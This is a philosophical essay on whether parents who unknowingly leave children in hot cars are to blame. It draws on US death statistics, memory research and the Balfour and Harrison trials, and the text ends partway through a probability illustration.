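# Parents who forget children in hot cars: a test of blame without choice

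## The puzzle of blaming a parent who forgot

A few dozen children die of heatstroke in parked cars in the United States each year. In a little over half of these deaths, a parent or another caregiver drove somewhere with the child, forgot the child was there, parked and walked away. Fatal forgetting is a death that follows when a caregiver unknowingly leaves a child in a car. Heatstroke sets in at a core body temperature of about 104°F (40°C), according to NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, and 107°F (just under 42°C) is fatal.

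Murray, Murray and colleagues, in *Responsibility for Forgetting*, describe a death in Texas that fits the common pattern. Kristie Reeve normally dropped her daughter Sophia at day care before working from home. One summer morning Reeve had an early meeting and Sophia was sleeping in, so Reeve's husband, Brett Cavaliero, was to take Sophia on his way to work. He forgot. By the time he remembered, Sophia had been in the closed car for several hours, and emergency workers declared her dead 80 minutes after he called 911. Cavaliero never explained in interviews why he forgot. Caregivers in these cases are usually hurrying to work, and having the child with them is usually a break from routine. David Diamond, a psychologist who studies memory, said in a CTV News article (2025) that the habit of driving a familiar route can suppress the reminder about the child.

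Some people respond to such parents with fury and others with pity. The parents mostly blame themselves. It is hard to say whether anyone is right to blame them, because the usual grounds for blame seem to be missing.

### How many children, and how they die

*Heatstroke Deaths of Children in Vehicles* (2026) counts 1,071 deaths from 1998 to 10 November 2026, an average of 37 a year. Twenty-six of them came in 2026 and 35 in 2025, though NHTSA gives 31 for 2025. The worst years were 2018 and 2019, with 53 deaths each. More than half of the children were under two, but their ages ranged from five days to 14 years.

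The compilers also used press reports to sort the 1,041 deaths from 1998 through 2025 by circumstance. A caregiver forgot the child in 551 of them (52.9%), the child got into the car alone in 248 (23.8%), and a caregiver knowingly left the child in the car in 228 (21.9%). The circumstances of the other 14 are unknown. Forgetting therefore accounts for about 20 deaths a year. Philosophers tend to give higher numbers. Murray and colleagues put it at 37, which is the average for hot-car deaths of every kind, and Amaya, in *Negligence*, puts it at about 30.

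The puzzle about blame arises only for the forgotten children. A caregiver who knowingly leaves a child in the car makes a decision that we can condemn or excuse, though it may rest on a bad guess about how fast a car heats up. When a child climbs into an unlocked car, nobody left the child there, so any fault has to lie in the supervision or the unlocked door. A parent who forgets does leave the child, but without deciding to and without knowing that the child is still in the car.

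*2026 Child Hot Car Deaths* (2026), by Kids and Car Safety, a group that tracks these deaths, lists the same 26 children case by case. The group classes 19 as "unknowingly left" and four as having gained access alone; it marks one simply "left" and two as unknown. Nineteen of 26 is well above the long-run share, but 26 deaths are too few to establish a trend, and the two organisations classify cases separately. Both depend on what outsiders could learn about a caregiver's state of mind, so the shares are estimates. Four of the 19 children were between four and six years old, so adults unknowingly leave older children as well as babies.

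### What kind of failure forgetting is

Philosophers class fatal forgetting as an unwitting omission, which is a failure to do something one should do without being aware of the failure at the time. Most unwitting omissions are trivial. In *Moral Responsibility for Unwitting Omissions*, Nelkin and Rickless (2017) mention someone who forgot to pick something up from the store as promised, alongside people who leave a dog in a hot car.

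Clarke, in *Ignorance, Revision, and Commonsense*, describes three ways people get into this condition. A driver thinking about work fails to notice a stop sign. A father lets his young son walk the dog alone because he doesn't think of the dog's past aggression, which he knows about. A woman named Carol, who always means to turn off her hot plate after breakfast, leaves for work one day without doing it, and her roommates lose their belongings in the resulting fire. A parent who forgets a child in a car resembles Carol, because the parent's intention to stop at the day care lapses. The parent also resembles the father, because the parent knows the child is in the back but doesn't think of it when it is needed.

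This makes forgetting different from ordinary ignorance. Amaya suggests asking what would correct the person's mistake. Some negligent people lack information, while others have it and need only a reminder. A parent at work who has forgotten the child already knows that hot cars are dangerous, and a colleague asking about the baby might be enough.

"It was an accident" does not quite fit either. Murray and colleagues use the example of stepping on a stranger's foot in the subway. It is an accident if the train lurches, and a mistake if you thought the foot was part of the train, because you acted on a false belief. They place forgetting between these two. A person can forget without believing anything false, when a true belief does not come to mind.

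### Causing a death, being to blame for it, and being punished

People who argue about these parents often confuse three separate questions. One is whether the parent caused the death. In the ordinary sense the parent did, since the child would have lived if the parent had stopped at the day care. But this does little to settle whether the parent is to blame. Clarke borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a truck driver who is driving legally kills a child who runs into the road. The driver caused the death but is not to blame for it.

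Blame here involves accountability, the kind of responsibility that makes guilt, resentment or indignation fitting. A grieving truck driver may feel guilty even though, as his friends correctly tell him, he has nothing to feel guilty about. To call a forgetful parent accountable is to claim that the parent's guilt, unlike the driver's, is fitting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* explains that most theorists also take blame to be a response to what the person did. On this view, it doesn't matter whether blaming parents would make other parents more careful. The word "responsible" alone blurs these distinctions, so Murray and colleagues asked the people in their experiments about fault, blame and guilt instead.

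Punishing a parent goes further than blaming them, and is usually up to the state. American prosecutors charge some of these parents and not others, and Amaya describes the legal outcomes as inconsistent. A person can be to blame even if no court should punish them. Amaya wonders whether people who want to let these parents off think the parents have suffered enough already. If so, that is a reason not to punish them, but it does not settle whether they are to blame, and may even presuppose that they are.

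Blame can be direct or derivative. Direct blame is for a failure in itself, while derivative blame is inherited from an earlier culpable act. Clarke's example is a clinician who knows that she must check the patient's chart against the label on the blood before a transfusion, knows that skipping the check is wrong, and skips it. She then gives the patient the wrong blood without realising it. If she is to blame for giving the wrong blood, she is to blame derivatively, through her earlier decision to skip the check.

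### Four claims that cannot all be true

With those distinctions in hand, the puzzle takes the form of four claims about a parent like the one in Texas.

1. The parent is to blame for the child's death.
2. A person is to blame for a harm only if it came from a choice to do wrong, from awareness of doing wrong or of running a risk, or from bad will, meaning ill will or too little concern for others.
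3. None of these was present when the parent walked away from the car.
4. None of these was present earlier, in anything that led to the forgetting.

Each of these claims is easy to believe on its own, but any three of them rule out the fourth. If blame requires a choice, awareness or bad will, and the parent had none of these at the car or beforehand, then the parent is not to blame. If the parent is to blame, then either the parent had at least one of these or blame does not require any of them.

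One part of the puzzle is the claim that the parent is to blame. Nelkin and Rickless observe that commonsense morality holds many people responsible for unwitting omissions, and experiments support this. Stanley and Sinnott-Armstrong's *Forgetting and blame* (2026) reports seven experiments with 6,181 participants in total. Participants ordinarily gave more blame to people who attributed a failure to forgetting than they otherwise would have, and tended to think that such a lapse could and should have been prevented. Forgetting did reduce blame when the person had tried to remember or had a cognitive impairment. These results concern failures of duty in general, and they are evidence of how people judge, so someone who thinks forgetful parents are blameless can accept them all and reply that people judge wrongly.

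The way excuses work supports the principle that blame needs a choice, awareness or bad will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a wall button that he takes for a light switch. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. "I didn't know" looks like a good excuse unless it was John's fault that he didn't know, say because he ignored a conspicuous warning sign above the button.

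Almost by definition, a parent who has forgotten a child in a car did not choose to leave the child and was not aware of doing so. Whether the parent showed bad will is more debatable, but many of these parents were by all accounts devoted.

The events beforehand are also often innocent. In the Texas case, two parents swapped a chore because of an early meeting and a child who slept late, and few people would call any of that wrong. Looking for an earlier fault also leads to a regress, as the Stanford Encyclopedia explains. Suppose the parent failed to take some precaution that morning. If the parent did not realise that skipping it was wrong, that failure was unwitting too, and the question of blame arises again one step further back. The philosophers Michael Zimmerman, Gideon Rosen and Neil Levy have each argued that the regress can end only where somebody knowingly did wrong. Zimmerman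 and Levy add that ignorant wrongdoing can very rarely be traced back to a knowing wrong.

Murray and Vargas (2020) note in *Vigilance and Control* that many theories tie responsibility for behaviour to something positive in the agent that explains it, but that in an unwitting omission there is "no obvious anchor". There are four main responses to the puzzle, one for each claim.

Tracing theorists reject claim 4 because they trace the parent's blame for the death to an earlier act or omission for which the parent was also to blame. Quality-of-will theorists who blame the parent reject claim 3 because they think the forgetting itself shows that the parent cared too little. Capacity theorists reject claim 2 because they think a parent can be directly to blame without any bad choice, awareness or bad will, if the parent could and should have remembered and had a fair opportunity to. Those who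 hold a no-blame view reject claim 1 and accept the other three.

Claim 2 is a general principle that holds for everyone or no one. Claims 3 and 4 are about particular people on particular mornings, so they have to be judged case by case and may be true of one parent but not another. A tracing theorist could therefore blame a parent who had dismissed a warning and excuse a different parent.

Theorists under one label also sometimes reach different verdicts. Angela Smith and Matthew Talbert both ground blame in quality of will. According to the Internet Encyclopedia, Smith thinks that forgetting a friend's birthday can express a judgment that the birthday does not matter much, but Talbert doubts that forgetfulness usually conveys much about what a person values. In the hot-car case, Smith's position leads toward saying that the parent showed bad will, and Talbert's leads toward saying that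 the parent is not to blame.

Tracing theorists also disagree about what blame must trace back to. The older version requires that the parent made some earlier decision, as the clinician did when she skipped the check. Nelkin and Rickless require only that the parent had an earlier opportunity to avoid the lapse and a general awareness that such a lapse was a risk. A parent could meet that condition without having decided anything.

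## Lyn Balfour, 2007: how a habit can displace an intention

On 30 March 2007, Raelyn (Lyn) Balfour drove to her job at the US Army's school for military lawyers in Charlottesville, Virginia, with her nine-month-old son Bryce in the back of the car. She meant to leave him at the babysitter's on the way but forgot, and he died in the school's parking lot. Prosecutors took Balfour to trial, where witnesses described much of that day under oath. The memory researcher David Diamond later opened a paper on children's deaths in hot cars with her story.

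The case bears on the third claim in the puzzle, that a parent who walks away from the car shows no bad choice, no awareness and no bad will. Many people find this hard to believe when the parent stayed away for a whole working day. Diamond's account of memory explains how it could be true.

### The morning of 30 March

Balfour had slept for roughly three hours the night before. At about 9pm she went to look after the small daughter of a friend, Erika Conely, whose husband was serving in Iraq and whose dog needed a vet. The Hook (2008), a Charlottesville weekly, reported from the trial that Conely had already tried three other people. Balfour did not get to sleep until 1am, and Bryce, who had a cold, woke her at about 3am.

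The drive was different too. Diamond (2019) explains in *When a child dies of heatstroke after a parent or caretaker unknowingly …* that either parent might take Bryce to the sitter on the way to work. The Balfours normally drove separately, but that week they had one car because a relative was using the other. Balfour therefore drove her husband, Jarrett, to his office first, planning to go on to the sitter's house and then to work.

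Bryce usually rode behind the front passenger seat. That morning Jarrett put him behind the driver, in an older car seat, because the couple did not trust the fit of their new one. The new seat stayed empty in its usual place. Balfour's lawyer later told the jury that on every other day an empty seat had meant there was no baby in the car. Bryce fell asleep. His bag normally travelled on the front passenger seat, where his mother could see it, but Jarrett was sitting there, so the bag went on the floor in the back.

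After dropping Jarrett off, Balfour spent 29 minutes on the phone with a nephew who had gambling debts and needed money. During the call she drove past the neighbourhood where the sitter lived. Diamond, and the journalist Gene Weingarten in *Fatal Distraction* (2009), describe a second urgent call during the drive, about a problem at work. But according to The Hook's trial report, the work problem, a mix-up over airline tickets for a dead soldier's family, began when Balfour reached the school at about 8:30am. If the trial report is right, the ticket problem came too late to explain the missed turn.

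Balfour kept a picture of Bryce on her desk and looked at it often that day, confident that he was at the sitter's. At 9:42am the sitter, Whitney Huff, called to ask where he was, but Balfour didn't answer. Huff had a new phone that held only Balfour's cell number, Weingarten writes, and the cell rang unheard in Balfour's pocketbook. Balfour noticed the missed call at around 3pm and left Huff a message at 3:11, according to The Hook's *Day 2* (2008). She wasn't worried, because the two were friends and often talked. When they finally spoke, at 3:58pm, Huff asked about Bryce. Balfour answered that Huff had him, then realized that she had left him in the car.

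The day's high was only 66°F (19°C). The medical examiner testified that in such weather a car parked on asphalt reaches 115°F (46°C) within 30 to 45 minutes, and that Bryce most likely died in the first half of the day. He had probably been dead for hours when his mother saw the missed call. It is unclear whether she could have saved him by answering at 9:42, more than an hour after she parked.

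### The trial

Prosecutors first charged Balfour with second-degree murder and felony child neglect. After a preliminary hearing, the case went forward on a charge of involuntary manslaughter, which carried a maximum of ten years in prison. According to C-VILLE Weekly's *Woman not guilty for infant's death*, the state had to prove that she acted with callous disregard for her baby's welfare.

The prosecutor, Elizabeth Killeen, found it incredible that a mother could fail to remember her son for seven and a half hours with his picture in the office. Balfour, however, thought Bryce was at the sitter's during that time. Killeen also argued that Balfour was at fault for the late night, the long phone call and a general habit of taking on too much. Through those choices, Killeen said, Balfour had "put herself in a situation" in which forgetting Bryce became possible. The defence lawyer, John Zwerling,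 agreed that Balfour took on too much and called it her tragic flaw, but pointed out that she did it to help other people.

The jury acquitted Balfour on 25 January 2008 after about 90 minutes. One juror said the first vote was 11 to 1, with the holdout undecided. The legal test was callousness, so the verdict does not settle whether Balfour was to blame in some lesser way. One juror told Weingarten that it may have been negligence but was an honest mistake. Balfour told Weingarten that she did not feel she needed to forgive herself, because what she did was not intentional. That is close to the puzzle's second claim, that blame needs a choice, awareness or bad will. Yet she had also told The Hook that she would never see her son grow up "all because of my mistake".

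### Remembering to remember

Diamond classes Balfour's lapse as a failure of prospective memory, the ability to remember to carry out an intention at the right moment. People usually recall a phone number because someone asks for it, but a driver who plans to stop at a pharmacy has to remember when it comes into view, without being asked.

Diamond uses the pharmacy to show how many steps a simple errand takes. The driver has to form the plan, remember it while doing other things, act on it at the right moment, and afterwards remember having done it. The driver seldom thinks about the plan the whole way. Usually it slips out of awareness and a cue has to bring it back, such as the time, a call from home, or a sneeze that reminds the driver of the cold medicine. If it slips and no cue comes, the driver goes straight home.

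The drive depends on habit memory, which holds learned routines that run with little conscious attention. People acquire these routines slowly and mostly without noticing, as they do when learning to balance on a bicycle. Habit memory lets a driver talk or plan the day while following a familiar road, but it can cause trouble when the day's plan requires leaving that road.

According to Diamond, different parts of the brain do these two jobs. The frontal and parietal cortex make the plan and keep it available. The hippocampus, which people need to form conscious memories, stores the fact that the child is in the car today. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, run the habits. The best-known evidence that these systems are separate comes from a patient known as H.M., who had the hippocampus removed on both sides of his brain. He could no longer form new conscious memories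 but still learned physical skills at a normal rate.

Diamond also proposes that the systems compete. While the basal ganglia guide a routine drive, activity in the hippocampus falls, and the driver may lose awareness of the child and of the plan to stop. Stress shifts control further towards habit. A strong enough cue, such as a cry from the back seat, can reactivate the memory.

This fits Balfour's drive fairly well. The sitter lived off the road Balfour took to work, so on days when Jarrett had Bryce, Balfour normally drove past. It fits Mark Warschauer, a California professor, even better. His ten-month-old son died in 2003, and The Hook reported that Warschauer's route on day-care days differed from his usual commute by a single turn.

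Balfour has a slightly different theory. She told Weingarten that dropping off her husband, which she did not normally do, may have put a mental check mark beside her son's drop-off. If so, she lost the plan because some part of her had marked it as done, not because habit pushed it aside. That would be a failure at the last of Diamond's steps. The court reports cannot settle which of these happened.

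The evidence for competition is also indirect. Diamond cites experiments on rodents and brain-imaging studies in which people's basal ganglia became more active as the hippocampus became less so. The imaging studies, some of which looked at how people learn to sort things into categories, make it plausible that one system can suppress the other, but none involved a driver who had to remember a stop. Diamond calls the application to hot cars a hypothesis.

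### How fast a busy person loses an intention

The experiments on busy people come closer to the situation in the car. In *Forgetting of Intentions in Demanding Situations Is Rapid*, Einstein, McDaniel and colleagues (2003) gave 40 students 32 minutes of tasks that changed every minute, such as trivia questions, sums and word ratings. When the screen occasionally turned red, the students had to wait until the next task began, 5, 15 or 40 seconds later, and then press the slash key. During this wait, half of the students also listened to a stream of digits and clicked a counter whenever they heard two odd digits in a row.

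Students without the digits remembered to press the key 92% of the time, and students with the digits 76% of the time. The length of the wait made no detectable difference, so the digits had their effect within five seconds. Afterwards every student could say what the red screen had meant. Those who forgot to press the key still knew the instruction but didn't think of it at the right moment, as happens to a parent who knows that the child goes to day care.

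Some of the 40-second waits also included a 15-second interruption, in which students compared line drawings (Balfour's interruption lasted 29 minutes). The interruption cut success from 90% to 58% among students without the digits, but made little difference among those already busy with the digits (75% against 70%). The pooled averages in the paper don't quite match these four figures, but its statistical analysis does.

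Deliberate memory techniques did not help much. In two further experiments, Einstein and colleagues told some students to keep rehearsing the instruction and others to picture themselves carrying it out. Neither group did better than students who got no such advice, but with 40 and 48 participants, these experiments could easily have missed a moderate benefit. McDaniel and Scullin (2010), in *Implementation intention encoding does not automatize prospective memory responding*, found that linking an intention to a specific cue improved memory, but memory still declined when the other work was demanding. These studies did not test whether people remember better when they care more.

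The students had to remember only an unimportant key press, and the waits were far shorter than a commute. A more important limit is that the experiments involved no habit. The tasks changed every minute, so the students never settled into a routine that could carry them past the moment for action. Einstein and colleagues showed that distraction alone can make people lose an intention almost at once.

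Another possible explanation doesn't involve a contest between habit and plan. Ferrara, Vena and colleagues (2013), in *Children left unattended in parked vehicles*, identified 16 Italian cases over two years and suggested that the cause lies in working memory, which holds whatever a person is attending to at the moment. Stress lets irrelevant information interfere with it. On this view, the nephew's call might have been enough to make Balfour forget, whatever road she was on. The two explanations are compatible, but they differ on how often parents should forget on an unfamiliar route. Such cases should be rare if habit is the main cause, and about as common as distraction would predict if working memory is.

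### Six risk factors, and what they can explain

Diamond lists six factors that make prospective memory more likely to fail. Lack of sleep and chronic stress weaken it in general. The other four act while a person has a plan to carry out. They are, roughly, acute stress or strong emotion, distraction and interruption, habitual activity, and the lack of a reminder.

All six factors were present on Balfour's morning. She had slept for about three hours, and her boss testified that "stressed out" was the best way to describe her. The nephew's call was upsetting and distracting. The last part of the drive was her usual route, and both the sleeping child and the bag were out of her sight. Diamond told The Hook that together these made "the perfect storm". He also thinks a single factor can be enough, such as a habitual drive that only sometimes includes the child.

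Such a list is easy to fit to a case afterwards. Many parents drive to work tired and worried, with a quiet baby in the back seat, and still stop at the day care. Measuring how much each factor raises the risk would require comparing the mornings that ended in a death with ordinary ones, and Diamond has no such comparison. Laboratory studies support the factors one at a time, as Einstein and colleagues' results do for interruption, but how they combine in a car is guesswork.

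Diamond's paper is a viewpoint article that draws on his work as an expert witness as well as on experimental research. He was in Charlottesville in 2008 as a possible witness for Balfour's defence. Much of what he knows about the lapses comes from parents who were recalling, after a child's death and sometimes under threat of prison, a moment when by their own account they were not thinking about the child. Even honest parents may give unreliable accounts of what was going on in their minds.

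In the paper, Diamond infers from the brain systems involved that these drivers did not act negligently and that such a death is not a crime. But presumably laziness and cruelty depend on brain systems too, and nobody thinks that this excuses them. Knowing how a lapse happens helps us judge blame only if the details of the mechanism matter morally, and some of them may. If Diamond is right, a parent can lose awareness of a child without any drop in concern, and he told Weingarten that the quality of earlier parental care seems irrelevant. That supports the third claim of the puzzle. It does not challenge the second, because a critic can accept Diamond's account of the hippocampus and still think that people are sometimes to blame for lapses that involve no bad will.

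### Why the belief lasted all day

Killeen was incredulous that a parent could lose track of a child for the rest of the day, not just for ten minutes, and online commenters often make the same point. Diamond answers that when the parent gets out of the car, they assume the drop-off has happened, and this assumption turns into a false memory of it. The parent is therefore not forgetting for eight hours in the sense that people imagine.

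His evidence comes from a well-known 1995 study in which the psychologists Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott had students listen to lists of related words. Each list suggested a word that was not on it, as *bed*, *rest* and *awake* suggest *sleep*. When the students wrote down what they remembered, they included the missing word 40% of the time in one experiment and 55% in another. Many were confident that they had heard it. Diamond notes that such memories can last overnight, as real ones do.

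The false-recall effect is solid but uneven. In *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists designed to produce it. With some lists, at least 60% of participants falsely recalled the missing word, but others worked much less well. Recalling a word that a dozen related words have just suggested also differs from remembering a trip to a babysitter that never took place. Diamond concedes that how a parent forms this false memory is not well understood.

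A parent may not need a false memory to believe the child was dropped off. Most people at work assume they locked the front door that morning without specifically remembering it. Balfour could have assumed in the same way that Bryce was at the sitter's, without seeming to recall handing him over. Diamond reports that the parents are universally certain they dropped the child off, but they could be certain of this without seeming to remember it.

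There is good evidence that these parents really believe the child is in someone else's care, and some of it does not depend on what they say later. At 3pm Balfour saw that the sitter had phoned that morning. She left a message asking for a call back and returned to work. Someone with even a faint doubt about where Bryce was would have run to the car. Other parents have driven to the day care after work to collect the child, with the body in the back seat, as Weingarten reports of Mary Parks of Blacksburg, Virginia.

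The belief also explains why the picture on the desk did not alert her. A mother who thinks her son is at the sitter's can look at his picture, think of him fondly and imagine him there. Only a reminder that he was not at the sitter's would have helped, and the 9:42 call was such a reminder.

This changes what Balfour can be blamed for. Forgetting need not involve a false belief, but Balfour's day seems to have involved both. She first forgot the plan somewhere on Route 29, and from the parking lot onwards she acted sensibly on a false belief. The seven and a half hours that struck the prosecutor are therefore weak evidence of callousness. Any fault in the forgetting itself has to lie in the few minutes when she could have turned off for the sitter's or looked behind her before locking the car.

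### The barriers between a lapse and a death

Most lapses of this kind do no harm. To explain why, Diamond borrows a model from the British psychologist James Reason, who studied industrial accidents. Reason pictured an organisation's safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, one behind another, with holes that open, close and move. A disaster happens only when holes in every slice line up. Weingarten had already described Balfour's morning in these terms in 2009.

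In Diamond's version, the danger begins when the driver loses awareness of the child, and four things can still prevent a death. A passenger may mention the child. Diamond told Weingarten that he once forgot his sleeping granddaughter on a drive to the mall until his wife mentioned her. If there is no passenger, the driver may notice a cue, such as a noise, the child's bag or a call from the day care. If the driver has already walked away, a passer-by may see the child and phone the police or break a window. If nobody comes, the weather, a covered parking space or a short absence may keep the car cool enough for the child to survive.

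On 30 March, Balfour's passenger had already got out of the car when she forgot her son. He was asleep, his bag was behind her, and she did not hear her phone when the sitter called. Nobody walking through the school's lot raised the alarm. The air was mild, but the sun heated the car.

The model organises a story but does not assign a probability to any barrier. The barriers are also not independent. For example, a sleeping baby makes no sound that might remind the driver or attract a stranger. Even a passenger may not prevent the error, since Diamond has worked on three cases in which the driver and the only passenger both lost track of the child.

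Counts of known incidents don't show how often the barriers work. Costa and Grundstein (2016), in *An Analysis of Children Left Unattended in Parked Motor Vehicles in Brazil*, found 31 incidents between 2006 and 2015, of which 21 were fatal. Caregivers had forgotten the child in 18 of the 21 fatal incidents but in only four of the ten where the child was found alive. It makes sense that forgotten children fare worse, because a caregiver who knows where the child is will probably come back. But taken at face value, these numbers would mean that 18 of every 22 forgotten children die. That can't be right, because, as The Hook noted, parents who find a forgotten baby alive don't publicize it.

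### How rarely a lapse kills

Unreported lapses can be found only by asking parents. Diamond cites a survey by Safe Kids Worldwide, a child-safety organisation, in which about 25% of parents of young children said they had at some time lost awareness during a drive that their child was in the car. That figure allows a rough estimate of how often a lapse ends in a death.

Caregivers' forgetting kills about 20 children a year in the United States, and about 3.6 million children are born there each year. That is roughly one death for every 180,000 births, a figure that does not depend on the survey. Now suppose that a quarter of each year's children have a parent who loses awareness of them in the car once during early childhood. As each new group of children is born, an older group grows out of the risk, so the number of lapses in a year is about a quarter of the number of births:

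0.25 × 3,600,000 = 900,000 lapses a year

20 deaths ÷ 900,000 lapses ≈ 1 death in 45,000 lapses

The calculation treats a survey of parents as if it were a survey of children. Most children have two parents who might forget them, which would raise the number of lapses. But many parents have more than one child, and counting those parents again for each child makes the total too high. These errors partly cancel. The estimate also allows each forgetful parent only one lapse. If they averaged five, there would be 4.5 million lapses a year and one death in 225,000. If only 5% of parents had actually had a lapse, there would be 180,000 a year and one death in 9,000. Under any of these assumptions, very few lapses end in death.

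The survey's main weakness is what it measured. Parents reported from memory on their own lapses, which many would be ashamed to admit and others might not have noticed. More importantly, losing awareness of a child "at some time during a drive" includes a father who is startled by a babble from the back seat after two minutes at the wheel, and does not mean that he got out and walked away. The figure of one in 45,000 is therefore the risk from the first slip of attention, and is a poor guide to the danger to a child whose parent has already left the car.

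That second risk must be much higher, but it can't be calculated from these numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that one lapse in a hundred lasts until the parent has locked the car and left. Parents would then unknowingly leave about 9,000 children behind each year, and about one in 450 of those children would die. If the true share were one in a thousand, about one in 45 would die. Janette Fennell, who founded the group that tracks these deaths, told The Hook that "it could happen to anyone". The survey supports her about the slip of attention, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone could make Balfour's whole mistake.

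James Schlothauer, the foreman of Balfour's jury, had once made a similar mistake. He told Weingarten that he and his wife had each thought the other was collecting their daughter from day care, and both arrived home without her. Their mix-up came at the end of the day, when the girl was safe indoors. Much of the difference in outcome looks like luck, since neither the Schlothauers nor the Balfours were obviously more careful with their children. If Balfour was to blame for the lapse itself, then a great many other parents are to blame for theirs, though not for a death. The number of such parents isn't a conclusive reason to blame none of them, since drivers who glance at their phones are still at fault even though many do it and get away with it.

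## Miles Harrison, 2008: does forgetting show too little care?

Diamond's account of memory explains how a devoted parent can forget a child. A common reply is that a parent who cared enough would have remembered, however tired or distracted. The death of Chase Harrison is a good test of that reply, because few parents can have gone to more trouble to have a child than his did.

### A father who wanted a child

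Miles Harrison, a 49-year-old businessman in northern Virginia, and his wife, Carol, were childless in their late forties and badly wanted to be parents. Weingarten reports that they travelled to Moscow three times, each time taking a ten-hour train into the provinces, to find and adopt Chase, an 18-month-old boy whose orphanage had seldom let him leave his bed. Chase needed special attention as a result, and Harrison's sister spent weeks helping the couple choose a day care. A neighbour remembered Harrison playing giddily with his son on the lawn.

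One day in July 2008, Harrison was supposed to drop Chase at day care before going to his office, a corporate-relocation business in Herndon. He had problems at work, made call after call on his cellphone, and forgot the stop. Chase died after nearly nine hours in his car seat in the office parking lot. When Harrison found him, he phoned Carol, who was on a bus home and heard only screaming. A hospital nurse later testified that Harrison refused sedation, saying that he did not deserve relief from the pain and that he wanted to feel it all and then die.

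Ray Morrogh, the local prosecutor, charged Harrison with involuntary manslaughter, saying it was worth reaffirming people's obligation to protect their children. When Weingarten asked Morrogh whether the same thing could have happened to him, he eventually said no: "I am a watchful father." Five days before Chase died, an electrician, Andrew Culpepper, drove his toddler home to Portsmouth, Virginia, went indoors and fell asleep, forgetting the boy was in the car. The prosecutor there, Earle Mobley, brought no charge, because Culpepper had not callously gambled with his son's life. Judge R. Terence Ney gave the same reason for acquitting Harrison after a three-day trial. Weingarten reports that Harrison tried to stand at the verdict and fell to his knees.

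The Russian Foreign Ministry protested against the acquittal and threatened to stop Americans from adopting Russian children. Harrison asked the Russian people for forgiveness and begged them not to punish everyone for his mistake. Russia banned adoptions by Americans at the end of 2012, largely in retaliation for American sanctions on Russian officials. The law became known as the Dima Yakovlev law, after the name Chase had before his adoption.

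Some American newspaper readers were harsher than the judge. One commenter on the *Washington Post*'s website wondered whether Harrison had ever really wanted a child. Another wrote that he was "too busy chasing after real estate commissions". The comments are cruel, but they are also claims that Harrison cared too little about his son or too much about his work. Philosophers who base blame on quality of will would say the commenters were at least looking for the right kind of fact.

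### What the quality-of-will view requires

Montminy (2021), in *Defending the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, gives the standard version of the view as the claim that a person is to blame for a wrong action if and only if it manifests ill will or a lack of goodwill. Hurting others out of hatred shows ill will, and lying for purely selfish reasons shows a lack of goodwill, because the liar doesn't give enough weight to other people's interests. Clarke's *Accounting for Failure* describes the fault a little more broadly, to include caring too much about something else. On that description, caring too much about his job would be enough to put Harrison at fault, even if he was not cold towards Chase.

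The difficult word in the definition is "manifests". When people knowingly do wrong, its meaning is fairly clear. If a woman detests a colleague and teases her cruelly at lunch, her wish to hurt is stronger than her concern for the colleague, and it produces the teasing. But Harrison never weighed Chase against anything, so a fault in his will could have contributed only by stopping him from realising that Chase was still in the car.

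Montminy takes an example of this from the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder. Victor, a professor, is unknowingly prejudiced against students who wear their baseball caps backwards. He gives one of them an unfairly low grade without realising it. Victor's goodwill may well be stronger than his prejudice, in which case he would correct the grade at once if he noticed it was unfair. But the prejudice still produced the grade, so he is to blame for it.

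This weakens a common defence of forgetful parents, that they run frantically to the car the moment they remember. Their reaction shows that they love the child more than their work. But Victor would also rush to put things right, so running to the car doesn't rule out some smaller lack of concern that made the forgetting possible.

On the quality-of-will view, someone who cared too little is to blame for forgetting only if they would have remembered had they cared enough. Montminy imagines a woman who doesn't care enough about her dog and forgets it in a hot car while she is inside a school, where she runs into a fight between parents, a sick child and talk of a bomb threat. If the stress would have made her forget however much she cared, she is not to blame for forgetting on this view. Blaming Harrison therefore requires showing both that he cared too little about Chase, or too much about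 something else, and that he would have remembered if he had had the right concern.

Not everyone who holds the view would need to ask how much Harrison cared. On Montminy's reading, the philosopher Michael McKenna thinks people are to blame only for what they know to be wrong, which clears Harrison immediately. The question arises only on versions of the view that allow blame for unwitting wrongs.

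### "If he had cared enough, he would have remembered"

People who say a parent like Harrison cared too little usually infer it from the fact that he forgot. That inference works only if parents who care enough always, or nearly always, remember. Without that premise, Harrison might have cared enough and still forgotten.

The direct evidence suggests that Harrison cared a great deal about Chase. Most of it came from relatives and friends, who had good reason to be generous because he was on trial, but his three trips to Russia are hard to dismiss. A critic might still say that only his concern for Chase that morning matters, and that his earlier devotion cannot prove it.

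Another of Weingarten's cases makes it harder to judge a parent's concern from a single morning. In June 2005 Mikey Terry, a Texas contractor who had recently been laid off, set out to drop his two daughters at different day cares. He dropped off the older girl, but on the way to the second day care he took a call about a permanent job and forgot six-month-old Mika, who died in the car. If forgetting showed too little care, Terry would have cared enough about one daughter and too little about the other on the same drive. It is much more plausible that he loved them both and forgot Mika because the call distracted him.

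The philosopher Angela Smith gives the best defence of the link between forgetting and caring. She argues that valuing a person involves more than sincerely saying so. If you judge that a friend matters, then rationally you should tend to notice things that affect the friend's welfare and remember them when they are relevant. If you fail to, that is some evidence that you don't really hold the judgment. On Smith's account, we can be answerable for forgetting something even if we made no choice, because forgetting, unlike a headache, reflects what we judge to be important.

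Smith's best-known example is forgetting a friend's birthday, and the argument is persuasive about someone who does it every year. It is less persuasive about a single lapse, because people who care also forget things occasionally. How much one lapse tells us depends on how common uncaring people are and how much more often they forget. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one parent in a hundred cares too little, and that these parents are ten times as likely as the others to forget a child in any given period. Of 10,000 parents, 100 care too little and 9,900 care enough. The chance that a parent who has forgotten is one of the uncaring ones is then:

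After one lapse: (100 × 10) ÷ (100 × 10 + 9,900) ≈ 9%

After two lapses: (100 × 10²) ÷ (100 × 10² + 9,900) ≈ 50%

After three lapses: (100 × 10³) ÷ (100 × 10³ + 9,900) ≈ 91%

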